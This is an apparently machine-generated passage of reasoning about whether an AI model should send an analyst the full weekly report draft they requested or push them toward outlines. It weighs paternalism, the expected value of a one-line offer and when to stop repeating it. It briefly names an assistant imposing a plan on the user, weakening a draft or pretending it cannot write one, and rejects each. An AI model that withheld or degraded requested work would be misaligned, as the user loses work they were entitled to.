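The assistant should send the draft if the standard is what the user wants now. What the user will want later doesn't settle the question, because it depends on what the assistant does now. The result under the reflection standard depends on whether the user had compared the two methods before making the nine earlier requests, and this user had not. A standard of no influence can't be met, since nine weeks of drafts have already influenced the user. The five-and-five plan passes the weaker test but would still be paternalistic if the assistant imposed it.

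The assistant can send the best complete draft it can write, with one sentence offering to comment on an outline next time. This does reasonably well by all of these standards, since the analyst gets what they asked for and learns about an option they have not tried. If the offer takes a minute to read and has a 10% chance of leading to a change worth 30 minutes to the analyst, the expected gain is three minutes. If a refusal lowers that chance to 2%, repeating the offer the following week would gain an average of 0.6 minutes, less than the minute it takes to read.

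The answer depends on the analyst's history and deadline. If they once told the assistant that they wanted to learn to write these reports alone, it should ask before drafting, as in the sweets example, and send the full draft if they confirm that they want it. If the report is due in an hour, the assistant can send the draft first and ask afterward. If the analyst has tried outlines for a month and gone back to drafts, the assistant has no reason to raise the subject.

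The assistant should not weaken the draft, pretend that it can't write one, or praise outlines more than the evidence supports. It should also comment on an outline as carefully as it writes a draft, because otherwise the results of the trial will reflect only the assistant's behavior. If the analyst declines the offer, the assistant should record the answer with its date and not repeat the offer until something changes, for example when the analyst mentions being unable to answer a question in a meeting.
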